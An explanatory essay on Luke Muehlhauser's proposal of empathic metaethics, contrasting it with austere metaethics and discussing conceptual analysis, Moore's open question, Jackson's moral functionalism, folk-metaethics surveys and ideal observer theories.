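# Empathic metaethics: finding what "ought" means by modelling the mind that asks

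## What is empathic metaethics?

Empathic metaethics is a proposal for answering people who ask what they ought to do but cannot say what they mean by "ought". Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on philosophy and rationality, set it out in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, through an imagined conversation. A woman called Alex asks how she can do what is right. An "Austere Metaethicist" asks what she means by "right". He will tell her which action is right according to the meaning she gives, but if she can give none, he says, she has "failed to ask a coherent question". Alex admits that she is not sure what she means, and he has nothing more to offer her. An "Empathic Metaethicist" then offers to help her decode the "cognitive algorithms", or mental processes, that made her ask. Once they understand those, he says, they can answer her question.

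Austere metaethics answers a moral question only after the asker has stipulated what the moral word means. Empathic metaethics tries to answer without that definition, by working out the reasoning that produced the question. Both are methods for handling moral questions, not moral codes, so adopting the empathic approach wouldn't by itself tell someone whether to eat meat or give to charity. Somebody would first have to work out the reasoning behind those questions.

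### The questions of metaethics

In his April 2011 primer, *What is Metaethics?*, Muehlhauser divided ethics into the usual three fields. Applied ethics covers particular problems, such as whether abortion is right or when lying is acceptable. Normative ethics is the search for the principles behind the answers, for instance that we should produce the greatest good for the greatest number, or that some rules are unbreakable. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. He distinguished all three from the anthropology of morals, the study of what people think is right. This distinction is especially important for empathic metaethics, which is an attempt to get from facts about what goes on in somebody's head to an answer about what is right.

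Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they make a moral claim. Cognitivists, as *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014) describes them, think that moral claims express beliefs, which might be true or false, but they disagree about what those beliefs are about. One account is that calling an action right means claiming that no alternative has better consequences, and another is that it means claiming that the action conforms with the norms currently in force. Non-cognitivists think that the speaker expresses something other than a belief, such as an emotion, so that "Stealing is wrong" is closer to "Stealing? Yuck!" than to a report. A cognitivist can still think that no moral claim is true. Error theorists think that people try to state facts when they make moral claims but always fail, which is how an atheist sees claims about what the gods have done. Naturalists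 think that natural facts make some moral claims true, and non-naturalists think that facts of a different kind do.

Muehlhauser declined to choose one account of moral language for everybody. He thought that some people who say stealing is wrong are venting, some are giving an order, and others are asserting that stealing is against God's will or that it usually adds to the world's pain. He addressed only people who are asserting something.

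For them, Muehlhauser's method was reduction. To reduce one kind of claim to another is to say, in terms of the second kind, what would make a claim of the first kind true. His model was the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. The answer is yes if "sound" means vibrations in the air and no if it means an experience in a listener. Once both parties drop the word and talk about vibrations or experiences, they have nothing left to argue over. Moral words can be treated the same way. Muehlhauser imagined the neuroscientist Sam Harris explaining that by "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Whether a Northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism is then an empirical question. He also imagined the theologian Bill Craig defining "ought" as what an essentially just and loving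 God approves of. The austere reply is that this definition refers to nothing real, since there are no gods.

Reduction faces a problem that David Hume raised in 1739. He remarked that writers on morality reason about what is and is not the case, then begin, without explanation, to talk about what ought and ought not to be. Many philosophers have concluded that no set of "is" statements can imply an "ought". Muehlhauser responded by requiring the speaker to state how the two are connected. For example, "If you desire to lose weight, then you ought to eat less than you burn" becomes a prediction that eating less than you burn will make it more likely that you get what you desire.

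That translation may leave something out. By the same rule, a poisoner ought to use the larger dose, and a bystander who objects that the poisoner ought not to poison anyone isn't disputing which dose works better. Muehlhauser had a more general argument. Whatever we are trying to refer to with "ought" either belongs ultimately to the world of mathematics and physics, in which case the gap can be bridged, or it doesn't, in which case the word refers to nothing. He conceded in a note that this assumes reductionism. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the concept of a reason cannot be helpfully explained in other words, would have rejected this choice.

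### Why take the harder route?

For a word like "sound", it is good enough to pick a definition, without decoding the brain of the person using it. Muehlhauser thought moral terms were different because they "are about what we want", and we often do not know what we want. If people rebuild the world to fit their current best guess about their wants, and that guess is wrong, they will get something they do not want. His worry was partly about artificial intelligence. Replying to a reader of *Metaethics: Where I'm Headed*, a plan he published in November 2011, he described the whole series as work at the edges of "Friendly AI", the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people.

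There is some reason to think Alex's predicament is common. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer and a persistent critic of the series, asked whether Muehlhauser had ever tried banning moral words in conversation with people who were confused about them. He had, and people usually discovered that they did not know what they meant by "morally good", unless they were theists. This is an anecdote without figures, though many readers could try the experiment on themselves.

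Wei Dai gave a better argument. Suppose a deontologist, who thinks that morality consists of duties, says that "we should do this" means that certain axioms make the action obligatory. A consequentialist says it means that the action has the best expected results. If both have reported their meanings correctly, they aren't disagreeing when one says "we should" and the other says "we shouldn't", just as two people aren't disagreeing if one uses "bank" for a riverside and the other for a lender. But they are sure that they disagree, so at least one of them has probably misreported what he means.

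G.E. Moore's open question argument shows the same contrast. Moore observed that whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", it seems sensible to ask of a thing with that property, "Yes, but is it good?" An austere metaethicist can dismiss the question, since the speaker has just stipulated what "good" will mean for the conversation, but an empathic metaethicist has to take it seriously because he is looking for what makes it feel open. Muehlhauser borrowed his explanation of that feeling from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. What we are trying to refer to by "good" is so large and complicated, and so hidden from us, that any short formula will leave something out, and we can feel that it does.

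In the comments to *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a reader called asr asked for a "linguistic metaethicist" who would simply report what competent English speakers mean by "moral". To asr, decoding a brain seemed excessive for practical purposes, and people already change one another's minds about moral questions without defining anything, as in the retreat of official racism and slavery. Muehlhauser replied that this sounded like ordinary conceptual analysis, which tests definitions against intuitions about cases to find what a concept covers, and which he had already argued against. His reply doesn't fully address the point about changing minds. If moral argument can make progress without definitions, that is a strong objection to the austere approach, which demands a definition, but a much weaker one to the empathic approach, which accepts that people can use a word well without being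 able to define it.

The premise that moral words are about what we want is easier to dispute. It seems to conflict with the essay's denial that there is any One True Theory of Morality, since it looks like a theory of what all moral words have in common. A believer who thinks that "ought" concerns God's commands will say that it has nothing to do with what he wants. So will philosophers like Parfit, who think some things are good whether or not they fit anything we already endorse. Muehlhauser needs the premise because without it there is no special reason to look for the answer to a moral question inside the person who asks.

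### Four senses of "meaning"

By June 2011 Wei Dai had begun to doubt that he understood how reduction, a view about what exists, relates to what sentences mean. In his example, Alice tells Bob, "It's raining outside. You should wear your rainboots." She wants the first sentence to convey that there are puddles on the ground, and Bob can also infer from it that he will get wet without an umbrella, but "it's raining" means neither of these things. Similarly, Bob can infer from "you should wear your rainboots" that there are puddles, but this does not show that the "should" sentence is about puddles.

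Muehlhauser replied by distinguishing several things people might mean by the "meaning" of a statement. Three of them involve truth conditions, the circumstances in which the statement would be true.

- What the speaker intended to assert, going by the truth conditions that the speaker would endorse when asked.
- What the sentence asserts, going by its grammar and the first definition of each word in the Oxford English Dictionary.
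- What the speaker intended to assert, going by the truth conditions that a full analysis of the cognitive algorithms behind the sentence would show. The speaker has no access to these.
- A sense that he ascribed to Will Sawin, another participant in the debate: a separate part of the mind handles reasoning about "ought", and the word gets its meaning from rules there that relate normative concepts only to one another, with no reference to physical things.

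Austere metaethics works with the stipulated meaning of a moral term, which is what the speaker would say it means when asked. If questioning reveals that by "Murder is wrong" someone means "Murder is forbidden by Yahweh", the austere metaethicist can mark the statement untrue and move on. Empathic metaethics looks for the intended meaning, which is what the speaker's use of the word is aimed at, whether or not the speaker can state it. Finding it would take an analysis of the algorithms in the speaker's mind. The two meanings can differ. Suppose a believer defines wrongness as what Yahweh forbids, then loses his faith but goes on calling murder wrong in just the same way. He had probably been aiming at something else all along. Muehlhauser suspected that a stipulated meaning of "ought" never matches the intended one.

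Wei Dai wanted to go further and stop calling the stipulated version a meaning. On his view, an early chemist who says "by 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston" has given a false theory of fire rather than the meaning of the word. The believer likewise has a theory of wrongness. Muehlhauser did not share this intuition, and he also defended stipulation on practical grounds, since people must write laws and medical guidelines long before anyone solves metaethics. But both agreed that finding the intended meaning was more important.

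There may be no such meaning to find. Wei Dai pointed out that a simple chatbot like Eliza, which replies by matching patterns in what people type, might print "murder is wrong", and that no inspection of its code would reveal conditions under which the sentence is true. Perhaps some human moral talk is like that. Muehlhauser said that he did not assume otherwise and called it an open research question. He had also admitted leaving this sense of "meaning" rather vague. The project therefore depends on Alex's question coming from a process orderly enough to give the question a meaning.

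### What became of the proposal

In the opening post of the series, *Heading Toward: No-Nonsense Metaethics*, dated 24 April 2011, Muehlhauser recalled predicting a few months earlier that "we could solve metaethics in 15 years", and added that he now thought much of it could be solved right away. He published the essay about Alex on 1 June and ended it by promising a first look at empathic metaethics in the next few posts. In August the series' index page, *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, which he edited under his user name lukeprog, still listed the same four posts "so far".

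The November plan outlines what he thought the missing part would involve. After several summaries of cognitive science, he meant to describe a "Great Chasm" between the tangle of processes that produces human behaviour and any orderly statement of what a person wants. A post on "value extraction" would cover the methods that economists and computer scientists use to work out people's preferences. Another post, on "value extrapolation", would cover how those preferences might change under better conditions, and he expected it to report mostly methods that do not work.

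He never wrote the promised posts. In 2017, in a text now on the page for *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, he called the series unfinished and offered a short sketch as its overdue conclusion. He had adapted the sketch from a report for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In it he treated his own moral judgements as forecasts of what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think. The published case for empathic metaethics therefore consists of the end of one essay, some replies to critics and this sketch, and anyone who wants to assess it has to work out a fair amount of the theory first.

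### Three claims to keep apart

In 2011, the Empathic Metaethicist offered to decode the processes that produced Alex's question, while the 2017 sketch concerned the values of an improved version of the person. Decoding was not enough because a complete record of how Alex's brain produced her question would include her mistakes, ignorance and mood as well as what she was really after, without showing which was which. Someone has to specify the improvements, such as more facts, more time and fewer errors, that would make her verdicts count. Philosophers call this idealisation, or extrapolation. Choosing the improvements seems to be a separate judgement, and a brain scan can't settle it.

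With idealisation added, the proposal makes three claims, about discovery, extension and meaning. The discovery claim is that we can find out what a person values by simulating their mind. Simulating a mind means predicting it by running a process like its own, in imagination or on a computer, instead of applying a theory of it. The extension claim is that the actions Alex's idealised self would endorse are exactly the ones she ought to do. A word's extension is the set of things it correctly applies to. The meaning claim is that "ought", when Alex says it, means what her idealised self would endorse. This is a separate claim because two phrases can share an extension but differ in meaning. For example, "the highest mountain on Earth" and "the mountain that Hillary and Tenzing climbed in 1953" both pick out Everest.

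Wei Dai gives the example of being at a restaurant, too tired to think, and asking his friend Bob, who knows him well, what he should order. Bob considers what he knows of Wei Dai's tastes and names a dish. "You should order this" cannot mean "this comes out best by Bob's calculation", because then it would be true even if Bob had miscalculated. Wei Dai soon found fault with his wider analysis of such sentences, but the point about error still holds. If Bob never made mistakes, his answers would always match the right order, and the extension claim would hold of him. "Should" would still not mean "Bob recommends it", because if it did, Bob could not have asked himself what his friend should order and then worked out the answer.

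The claims can fail separately, although the meaning claim, if true, entails the extension claim. Simulation might reveal someone's values even if those values did not determine what he ought to do. An idealised verdict might also settle what Alex ought to do even if no one could run the simulation needed to find it. For practical purposes, Alex could do without the meaning claim. If someone could show her what she would conclude under the right improvements, and if such conclusions always coincided with what she ought to do, she would know how to act even if she could not say what she had meant by "right".

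## Why not find the meaning of "ought" by conceptual analysis?

Philosophers have long had a method for defining words that people, like Alex, can use but cannot define. They propose a definition, look for a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and revise it. This method of cases is the usual form of conceptual analysis. It needs only a competent speaker to judge whether the word fits each case, so it can be done without brain scans. If it worked for "ought", there would be much less reason to attempt something as ambitious as decoding the mind that asked the question.

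### Testing definitions against cases

In *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, Laskowski and Finlay trace the method in Western philosophy back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates examines the proposal that the pious is what the gods approve of. On the classical view, a concept supplies conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for something to fall under it. Anyone who has the concept grasps these conditions in some way, so a philosopher can discover them by reflection.

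Muehlhauser thought that conceptual analysis had wasted a great deal of moral philosophers' time. In his version of the puzzle about the falling tree, Albert and Barry argue over the word "sound". Albert points out that his computer can record a sound when nobody is around, and that the resulting "sound file" stores a pattern of vibrations. Barry replies that if there could be aliens who have no organ for detecting vibrations but still hear sounds in their heads, then sounds can't be vibrations. Both arguments are reasonable evidence about how people use the word, but neither adds to what we know about the tree.

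Muehlhauser's moral example was a man called Roger, who thinks that "morally good" means whatever produces the greatest pleasure for the greatest number. A conceptual analyst asks Roger to imagine that scientists connect everyone to machines that give them constant pleasure, then shoot each person into deep space, where nobody can interfere with them. Roger doesn't think this would be good, so he decides he must have meant whatever gives the greatest number of people the feeling of getting what they want. The analyst then describes machines that make people believe, falsely, that they have everything they want. Roger gives up that definition too, and Muehlhauser expected the cycle of definitions and counterexamples to go on for centuries.

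Real discussions do sometimes go like this. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described justified true beliefs in 1963 that many people would not call knowledge. In a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's views on analysis, one reader claimed that philosophers had since found the right definition. He said that you know something if you would always believe it when it was true and never when it was false. Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, imagined a man who has irrationally decided to believe everything in a book. The book's author lies about almost everything, but a compulsion makes him tell the truth about the colour of the socks his mother wore on the day he was born. The man would be right about the socks whatever colour they were, yet he doesn't seem to know their colour. The first reader withdrew his claim and went back to thinking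 that "knowledge" is a fuzzy word.

I don't think these exchanges are complete failures, since both men learned something. The reader learned that he cares about how a belief comes to match the truth, and Roger learned that he cares about more than how people feel. Neither ended up with a definition, but anyone who wanted to help Roger do what is good would want to know what he had learned.

In a note to *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser argued that even a finished analysis would have little value. People learn words through different experiences, so Albert and Barry probably have slightly different concepts of sound. Even if they agreed, a third person could arrive with different intuitions and restart the argument. He also thought a deliberately chosen definition can be more useful than one that fits everybody's intuitions, and gave the example of the International Astronomical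 Union's 2006 definition of "planet".

The planet example supports austere metaethics much better than it supports empathic metaethics. An astronomer can adopt the official definition of "planet" without losing anything he wanted from the word, but if Alex adopts a convenient definition of "right", she loses the question she was trying to ask. Empathic metaethics therefore has roughly the same aim as conceptual analysis, to find out what somebody already means. Muehlhauser's disagreement with the analysts has to be about method. He thought introspection cannot reach the intended meaning, so definitions built from it will keep failing.

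### Moore's open question

Moore had a different explanation for the failures, which is that there is nothing to find. He contrasted his open question, "Yes, but is it good?", with closed ones such as "He's an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?", where anyone who understands the question can see that the answer is yes. Laskowski and Finlay set out his argument in steps, which go roughly like this:

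1. If a definition of a word is correct, competent users of the word will find it obvious that whatever fits the definition also fits the word, and the other way round.
2. There is no description for which this is obvious in the case of "good".
3. Therefore no description is a correct definition of "good".
4. Therefore the concept of good is simple and has no parts to analyse.
5. Therefore goodness itself is a simple property.

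Philosophers have objected to almost every step. Step 5's move from concept to property seems to be a mistake, because water is H₂O even though someone can understand the word "water" and still wonder whether it is. Step 2 covers every possible definition of "good", including those nobody has thought of, and Laskowski and Finlay regard the failure of the definitions tried so far as weak evidence for it. Step 1 leads to the paradox of analysis. If every correct analysis has to be obvious, no correct analysis can teach us anything, but some apparently do.

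Yudkowsky replies that no short formula can capture what we mean by "good". This in effect rejects step 1 and explains why step 2 looks true. Roger can use the word without seeing the structure behind it. Each definition he tries leaves out most of that structure, and he notices a bit of what is missing when he considers the analyst's cases. Laskowski and Finlay also mention that the concept might simply be very complex.

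This seems to me a good reply to Moore's argument, but it does little to show that Yudkowsky is right, because Moore also predicts that Roger's definitions will leave the question open. We might try to test between the two views by giving Roger longer definitions and seeing whether his doubts shrink, but Moore could accept that they do. As a list of natural properties grows, it might match the good things more closely without being what "good" means. That would be enough for Alex, who only needs a reliable way to pick out the right actions.

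Will Sawin raised a different worry about huge definitions in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), a LessWrong post that argues against defining "ought" in physical terms. When a simple word has a really long definition, he wrote, "we should worry that something is up." He thought that the definition of "should" comes out long because it lists everything we believe is important. People with different lists would then mean different things by "should", and the theory would treat their disagreement about what is important as a difference in vocabulary. This is a better reason to worry than length alone, which doesn't seem very suspicious. Most people can recognise a friend's face immediately, but would need pages to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

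### Jackson's network of platitudes

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a form of conceptual analysis that doesn't look for a short definition of any single moral word. His proposal, moral functionalism, defines all the moral words together by their places in a network. Muehlhauser discussed it at some length, partly because Yudkowsky had said it was the closest thing in mainstream philosophy to his own view.

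Jackson begins with platitudes that people who use moral language generally accept. Some connect ordinary descriptions with moral ones, for example that an intentional killing is normally wrong. Others connect moral words with each other, such as that the best option is the right option. A third kind describes how moral judgements affect people, for instance that someone who judges an act to be right usually has at least some desire to do it. The platitudes that count are those of mature folk morality, meaning what our shared moral opinions would become after enough debate and criticism, so the current ones are open to revision.

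The next stage is a technique that philosophers developed for the theoretical terms of science and named after Frank Ramsey. Suppose that a very simple morality has only three platitudes:

- Killing an unwilling person for fun is wrong.
- An act is right exactly when it is not wrong.
- People usually avoid acts that they believe are wrong.

Write them as one long sentence, replace "right" with the variable R and "wrong" with the variable W, and say that there are properties that fit. If x stands for any act, Fx means that x is the killing of an unwilling person for fun, and A(W) means that people usually avoid acts that they believe have W, the result is:

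∃R ∃W [ ∀x (Fx → Wx) ∧ ∀x (Rx ↔ ¬Wx) ∧ A(W) ]

The Ramsey sentence of the toy morality contains no moral words. In English, it is: "There are two properties, A and B, such that every killing of an unwilling person for fun has B, every act has A exactly when it lacks B, and people usually avoid acts that they believe have B." If exactly one pair of properties makes this sentence true, then "right" names A and "wrong" names B. We have to investigate the world to find out which properties they are.

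Jackson can therefore explain why Moore's questions feel open. Someone can know what role wrongness plays without knowing which property plays it, just as people knew a good deal about what genes did before they knew that genes were made of DNA. And since each platitude can be revised, none of them would completely close the question.

Jackson had a good reason for starting from common opinion. If we want to address other people's moral concerns, he wrote, "we had better mean what they mean". Muehlhauser answered that people are confused about what they mean, which platitudes should matter and by how much, so he expected the argument over definitions to continue in a new form. I think this damages Jackson's theory less than Muehlhauser supposed. Jackson doesn't need everybody to agree now, because his theory refers to morality as it stands after a lot of argument. But this means that nobody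 can write out the real Ramsey sentence today, and that the theory rests on an uncertain assumption about where the argument will end.

Laskowski and Finlay also object that the theory gets the order of discovery wrong. According to Jackson, we recognise wrongness through our knowledge of platitudes, such as "killing for fun is wrong". It seems more natural to say that we accept that platitude because we can already see that killing for fun is wrong.

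The best-known technical difficulty is the permutation problem, which Michael Smith raised in 1994. The Ramsey sentence can name properties only if exactly one set of properties fits it, and several might. If we keep only the platitude that an act is right exactly when it is not wrong, any property and its opposite will satisfy it in either order, so nothing distinguishes right from wrong. The other two platitudes prevent the swap by connecting W to killing and to what people avoid.

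The three platitudes still don't pick out a single property. Let W be "harms someone without their consent". Killing an unwilling person for fun has this property, people usually avoid acts that they believe have it, and R can be its opposite. Now let W be "harms someone without their consent or breaks a promise", and let R be the opposite of that. All three platitudes are still true. But breaking a promise to someone who has died, when this harms nobody, is wrong under the second assignment and not under the first, and the toy morality doesn't determine which assignment is correct.

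An obvious reply is to add platitudes. "Breaking a promise is normally wrong" would exclude the first assignment, and a real moral outlook contains thousands of such opinions, many about ordinary things like pain and fairness. This helps as long as people share the opinions. But people often disagree on the questions Alex is most likely to ask, such as how much she should give to strangers, and adding one side's opinions would decide those questions by fiat. If another community's mature morality contained different platitudes, its word for "wrong" might also name a different property from ours, a possibility philosophers discuss as Moral Twin Earth.

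A defender of Jackson can also accept some imprecision in what moral terms refer to. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the philosopher David Lewis considers the view that imperfect candidates for the name "value" are good enough to have it. On this view, several properties could each deserve the name "wrongness" fairly well. If an act had some of these properties but not others, there would be no definite answer to whether it was wrong. That is tolerable if such cases are rare.

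Smith himself gave up on removing every normative word and analysed what is desirable as what we would desire if we were fully rational. This avoids having to identify rightness from a network of non-moral descriptions, but it moves much of the normative content of "right" into "rational".

### What do ordinary speakers mean?

How much of a network ordinary speakers share is partly an empirical question. Most of the research has examined one candidate platitude, that moral claims are objectively true or false. Researchers commonly tell participants that someone disagrees with them about a moral issue and ask whether at least one of the two must be mistaken. They classify those who say yes as objectivists.

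Surveys have found a nearly even split between objectivists and everyone else. In an influential set of studies published in 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that religious belief was the best predictor of objectivism among those they examined. Their participants were also less objectivist about issues the public argues over, such as abortion. If objectivity were part of what "wrong" means, we wouldn't expect people to drop it for some topics and keep it for others, although speakers can be mistaken about what their words imply.

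Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright designed a new survey for *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020) because of doubts about whether earlier ones were valid. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own moral beliefs and those that prevail in their culture.

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, published the same year, Lance Bush and David Moss argued that most participants in such studies do not understand the questions as researchers intend. For example, a participant might say that two people who disagree about stealing can both be right because she imagines that one of them is thinking about a starving thief. Her answer would then concern the circumstances of the theft and would not show whether she is an objectivist.

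The philosopher Jesse Prinz tried a less direct question. He asked undergraduates to suppose that scientists had discovered two different kinds of things that people call immoral. They could say that the word is misleading and that two new words might be better, or that the discovery doesn't affect the word because we react in the same way to both kinds. For "immoral", 75% kept the word. The same share kept "red" and 90% kept "humorous", whereas 55% thought it might be better to replace "tuberculosis" and 65% thought so of "beetle". This is some evidence that people use "immoral" for whatever produces a certain reaction in them, without assuming that it names a single kind of thing. But the percentages would fit groups of only twenty students, and the option of keeping the word included a reason for choosing it.

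Researchers can also look at how people talk when nobody is asking them about metaethics. Some non-cognitivists think that moral claims work like orders or requests. In 2011 Ian Olasov searched large collections of speech and writing to see whether moral words tend to occur near expressions people use to urge each other to act, such as "let's". He found a slight negative relationship overall, and a negative one in 17 of the 19 categories of text. This is only weak evidence against the view that moral claims are directives, because a sentence like "That would be wrong" can stop someone from doing something without an expression like "let's" nearby.

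Jackson could build his network without a platitude about objectivity, so these results don't refute him. Because people's answers vary with the topic and the wording, the results are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn what people mean by asking them, including the austere metaethicist, who relies entirely on asking.

### Letting people choose their definitions

The austere metaethicist can reply that he isn't trying to discover what everyone means by "ought". Each speaker can say how he will use the word, and the conversation can move on to the facts. Just asking what a speaker means is sometimes very useful. For example, the theologian Bill Craig says that only God could make morality objective. Muehlhauser noticed that on a single page Craig uses "objective" sometimes to mean independent of the opinions of people, and sometimes to mean independent of the opinions of humans.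 Craig's God is a person but not a human, so a morality based on God's approval is objective only in the second, weaker sense. A morality based on the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, would be objective in that sense too, so Craig's claim sounds much less impressive.

Wei Dai complained that the central disputes in ethics are different. An example is the dispute between his deontologist and his consequentialist, which vanishes once each stipulates a meaning for "should".

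The same thing happens to two people who disagree about how to make decisions. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A very good predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist looks at how much money you should expect to have, given that you make a certain choice:

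- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

She says you should take one box. A causal decision theorist looks at what your choice can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both, so he says you should take both. If each of them uses "should" to mean "comes out best on my formula", both can be right and they have nothing to argue about. But each still thinks the other is giving you bad advice.

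Wei Dai imagined facing this choice and asking his friend Bob, a causal decision theorist, what he should do. Bob tells him to take both boxes. Bob can't mean only that the causal formula favours taking both boxes, because that would be true even if his advice was bad. He presumably also means that causal decision theory is the correct theory, and Wei Dai couldn't see how to restate this part in terms of mathematics or physics. By Muehlhauser's argument about reduction, Bob has to either find out what "correct" refers to or admit that this part of his advice isn't true, and stipulating a meaning doesn't help him do either.

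In the discussion of *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, Wei Dai also disputed the example of the tree, which had made stipulation look attractive. We settled that argument by realising that "sound" names two related concepts, vibrations and experiences. People asked to define "sound" before they understood this would have given confused answers. He thought that asking for definitions of "morally good" now gets the order wrong, because we don't yet have a similar understanding of morality. The chemist who defines fire as the release of phlogiston is in the same position. An austere metaethicist who treated him as Muehlhauser treated Craig would have to tell him that there is no such thing as fire.

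Muehlhauser did not share Wei Dai's intuitions about meaning, but he didn't want to settle the matter by trading intuitions, which he regarded as more conceptual analysis. He saw stipulation as a way to clear up confused debates before starting on empathic metaethics. When a critic objected that people who argue about moral realism are arguing about the intended meaning of "morality", he agreed that philosophers usually are. He also accepted that he had not dissolved the question people are really asking.

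His most interesting answer was that he was fairly sceptical that humans share a concept of morality. If they don't, the deontologist and the consequentialist could be wrong to think they contradict each other. I doubt this would end their dispute. Suppose two members of a hospital committee agree on all the medical facts and accept each other's definitions of "should". They still have to decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Sawin's complaint applies here, because they disagree about what is important, and changing the vocabulary hides that disagreement without resolving it.

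Empathic metaethics can face the same problem. If decoding showed that the two committee members meant different things, both statements could again be true, and they would still have to decide who gets the kidney. Wei Dai's argument favours the empathic approach over the austere one only if people's intended meanings have more in common than their stipulated definitions do.

### How much do the two methods share?

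Some philosophers who analyse moral concepts no longer think we can understand our own concepts just by reflecting. Laskowski and Finlay recommend the methods of linguistics, in which researchers form a hypothesis about what a word means, work out which sentences speakers should accept if it is true, and check whether they do. Speakers' gut reactions to sentences are the data, and the concept is the hidden cause that would explain them. Laskowski and Finlay credit this approach with a lot of progress since the 1970s, especially Angelika Kratzer's work on words like "ought" and "must". The approach sounds quite similar to what the Empathic Metaethicist offers to do for Alex.

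We can learn only so much from sentences. In *Conjuring Ethics from Words*, McKeown-Green, Pettigrove and Webster (2012) describe a New Zealander trying to understand the American word "drugstore". Splitting it into "drug" and "store" doesn't help her much, and neither does translating it, because a drugstore is a bit like a chemist and a bit like several other kinds of shop. She will probably need to visit one. They also point out that behaviour is evidence about concepts. We can learn something about what you regard as red from the traffic lights you stop for, and something about what we regard as a person from the individuals we count in a census.

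People already seem to treat moral views this way. Prinz described a student, Fred, who says that smoking marijuana is acceptable but feels disgusted when his friends smoke it and ashamed when he does. In a small group of undergraduates, 68% thought that Fred really believes it is wrong. Another group read about Frank, who calls smoking marijuana wrong but feels no anger, disgust or shame about it, and 89% thought that he really finds it acceptable. Prinz acknowledged that folk beliefs about moral judgement may be mistaken. Still, most of these students did not think that what Fred and Frank said settled what they believed.

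An analyst who used all of this evidence would be doing much of what empathic metaethics requires, and he would meet one of the same difficulties. Finlay argues that every "ought" is relative to some end, so we can always expand an "ought" sentence with a phrase beginning "in order that". McKeown-Green and colleagues reply that Finlay must judge whether the expansion loses anything, and that he can only do so by relying on the understanding of "ought" he is supposed to be explaining. Somebody who had decoded Alex's brain would also need to check that his reconstruction answered the question she was asking. He would naturally do this by describing some cases and seeing whether she judges them as he predicts.

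Both methods can therefore use Roger's objection to the pleasure machines. The analyst usually treats it as enough to refute a definition, while the Empathic Metaethicist also has to ask whether Roger's reaction is a mistake. Perhaps Roger was picturing how cold and lonely deep space would be, although the people in the machines would feel neither cold nor lonely, and he would change his mind if he thought about it for longer. Jackson's appeal to mature folk morality allows for such corrections, but he leaves them to a whole community and its arguments. Both methods still need a way to decide which changes of mind count as improvements.

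## Whose idealised reasoning is supposed to settle what we ought to do?

If Roger changes his mind about the pleasure machines, he may be correcting a mistake, or he may just be tired of the conversation. To tell the difference, we need to know what condition he should be in when he makes up his mind. Philosophers have described such conditions since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would want now if he could accurately foresee the consequences of everything he might do.

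According to Loeb (1995), theories like this combine two intuitions. One is that what is good for someone must be connected with what moves her. The other is that her motives are better when she knows the facts. Somebody who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water wants to drink it, but that tells us very little about what is good for him. We learn more from what he would want if he knew what was in the glass.

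The theories differ on whose desires to start with and how to improve them. They also don't all define the same word. Some are about what is good for a particular person, whereas Alex asked what is right.

### The ideal observer

Roderick Firth left the asker's own desires out of his definition. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed that to make a moral claim about an action is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. An ideal observer is an imagined judge with these traits:

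- omniscience about non-moral facts
- "omnipercipience", the power to imagine things vividly, such as how an action feels to everyone it affects
- disinterestedness, so that he has no personal stake in the outcome
- dispassionateness, so that anger or jealousy doesn't affect his reaction
- consistency
- normality in all other respects

Most of these traits correspond to complaints we make about real judges. If a teacher punishes a boy for hitting someone, his parents might object that she didn't know the other child had hit him first, or that she was in a bad mood. Firth limited the omniscience to non-moral facts because an observer who already knew which actions were right would be no help in defining "right".

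Richard Brandt gave a similar definition in 1959, on which one thing is better than another if anyone who was impartial, calm, otherwise normal, and fully informed and vividly imaginative about both would prefer the first. Neither philosopher needed such a person to exist, just as a court can ask what a reasonable person would have done without finding one. Adam Smith had already given an imagined impartial spectator a similar role in the eighteenth century.

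Suppose Alex joins the hospital committee that decides who gets the kidney. An ideal observer wouldn't favour a friend, but being unbiased isn't enough to choose between patients. If one patient is younger and the other has waited longer, the observer still has to care more about one of these facts, and the only trait on the list that could explain this is his normality. Under Firth's definition, a choice is right only if every ideal observer would make it, so if some normal observers would choose the younger patient and others would choose the one who has waited longer, the definition makes neither choice right.

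### Desires that survive the facts

By the time of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt was starting from the desires a person already has. He tested them by what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about relevant information at an appropriate time, guided only by facts and logic and not by a therapist's advice. For example, a woman who has avoided dogs since one bit her as a child might picture, whenever she sees a dog on a lead, how rarely such dogs bite anyone. Brandt calls her desire to cross the road irrational if this would eventually remove it, and rational if it would not. She doesn't have to be omniscient, because the therapy covers only what Brandt called "all available relevant information", a phrase whose definition Velleman (1988) quotes and paraphrases.

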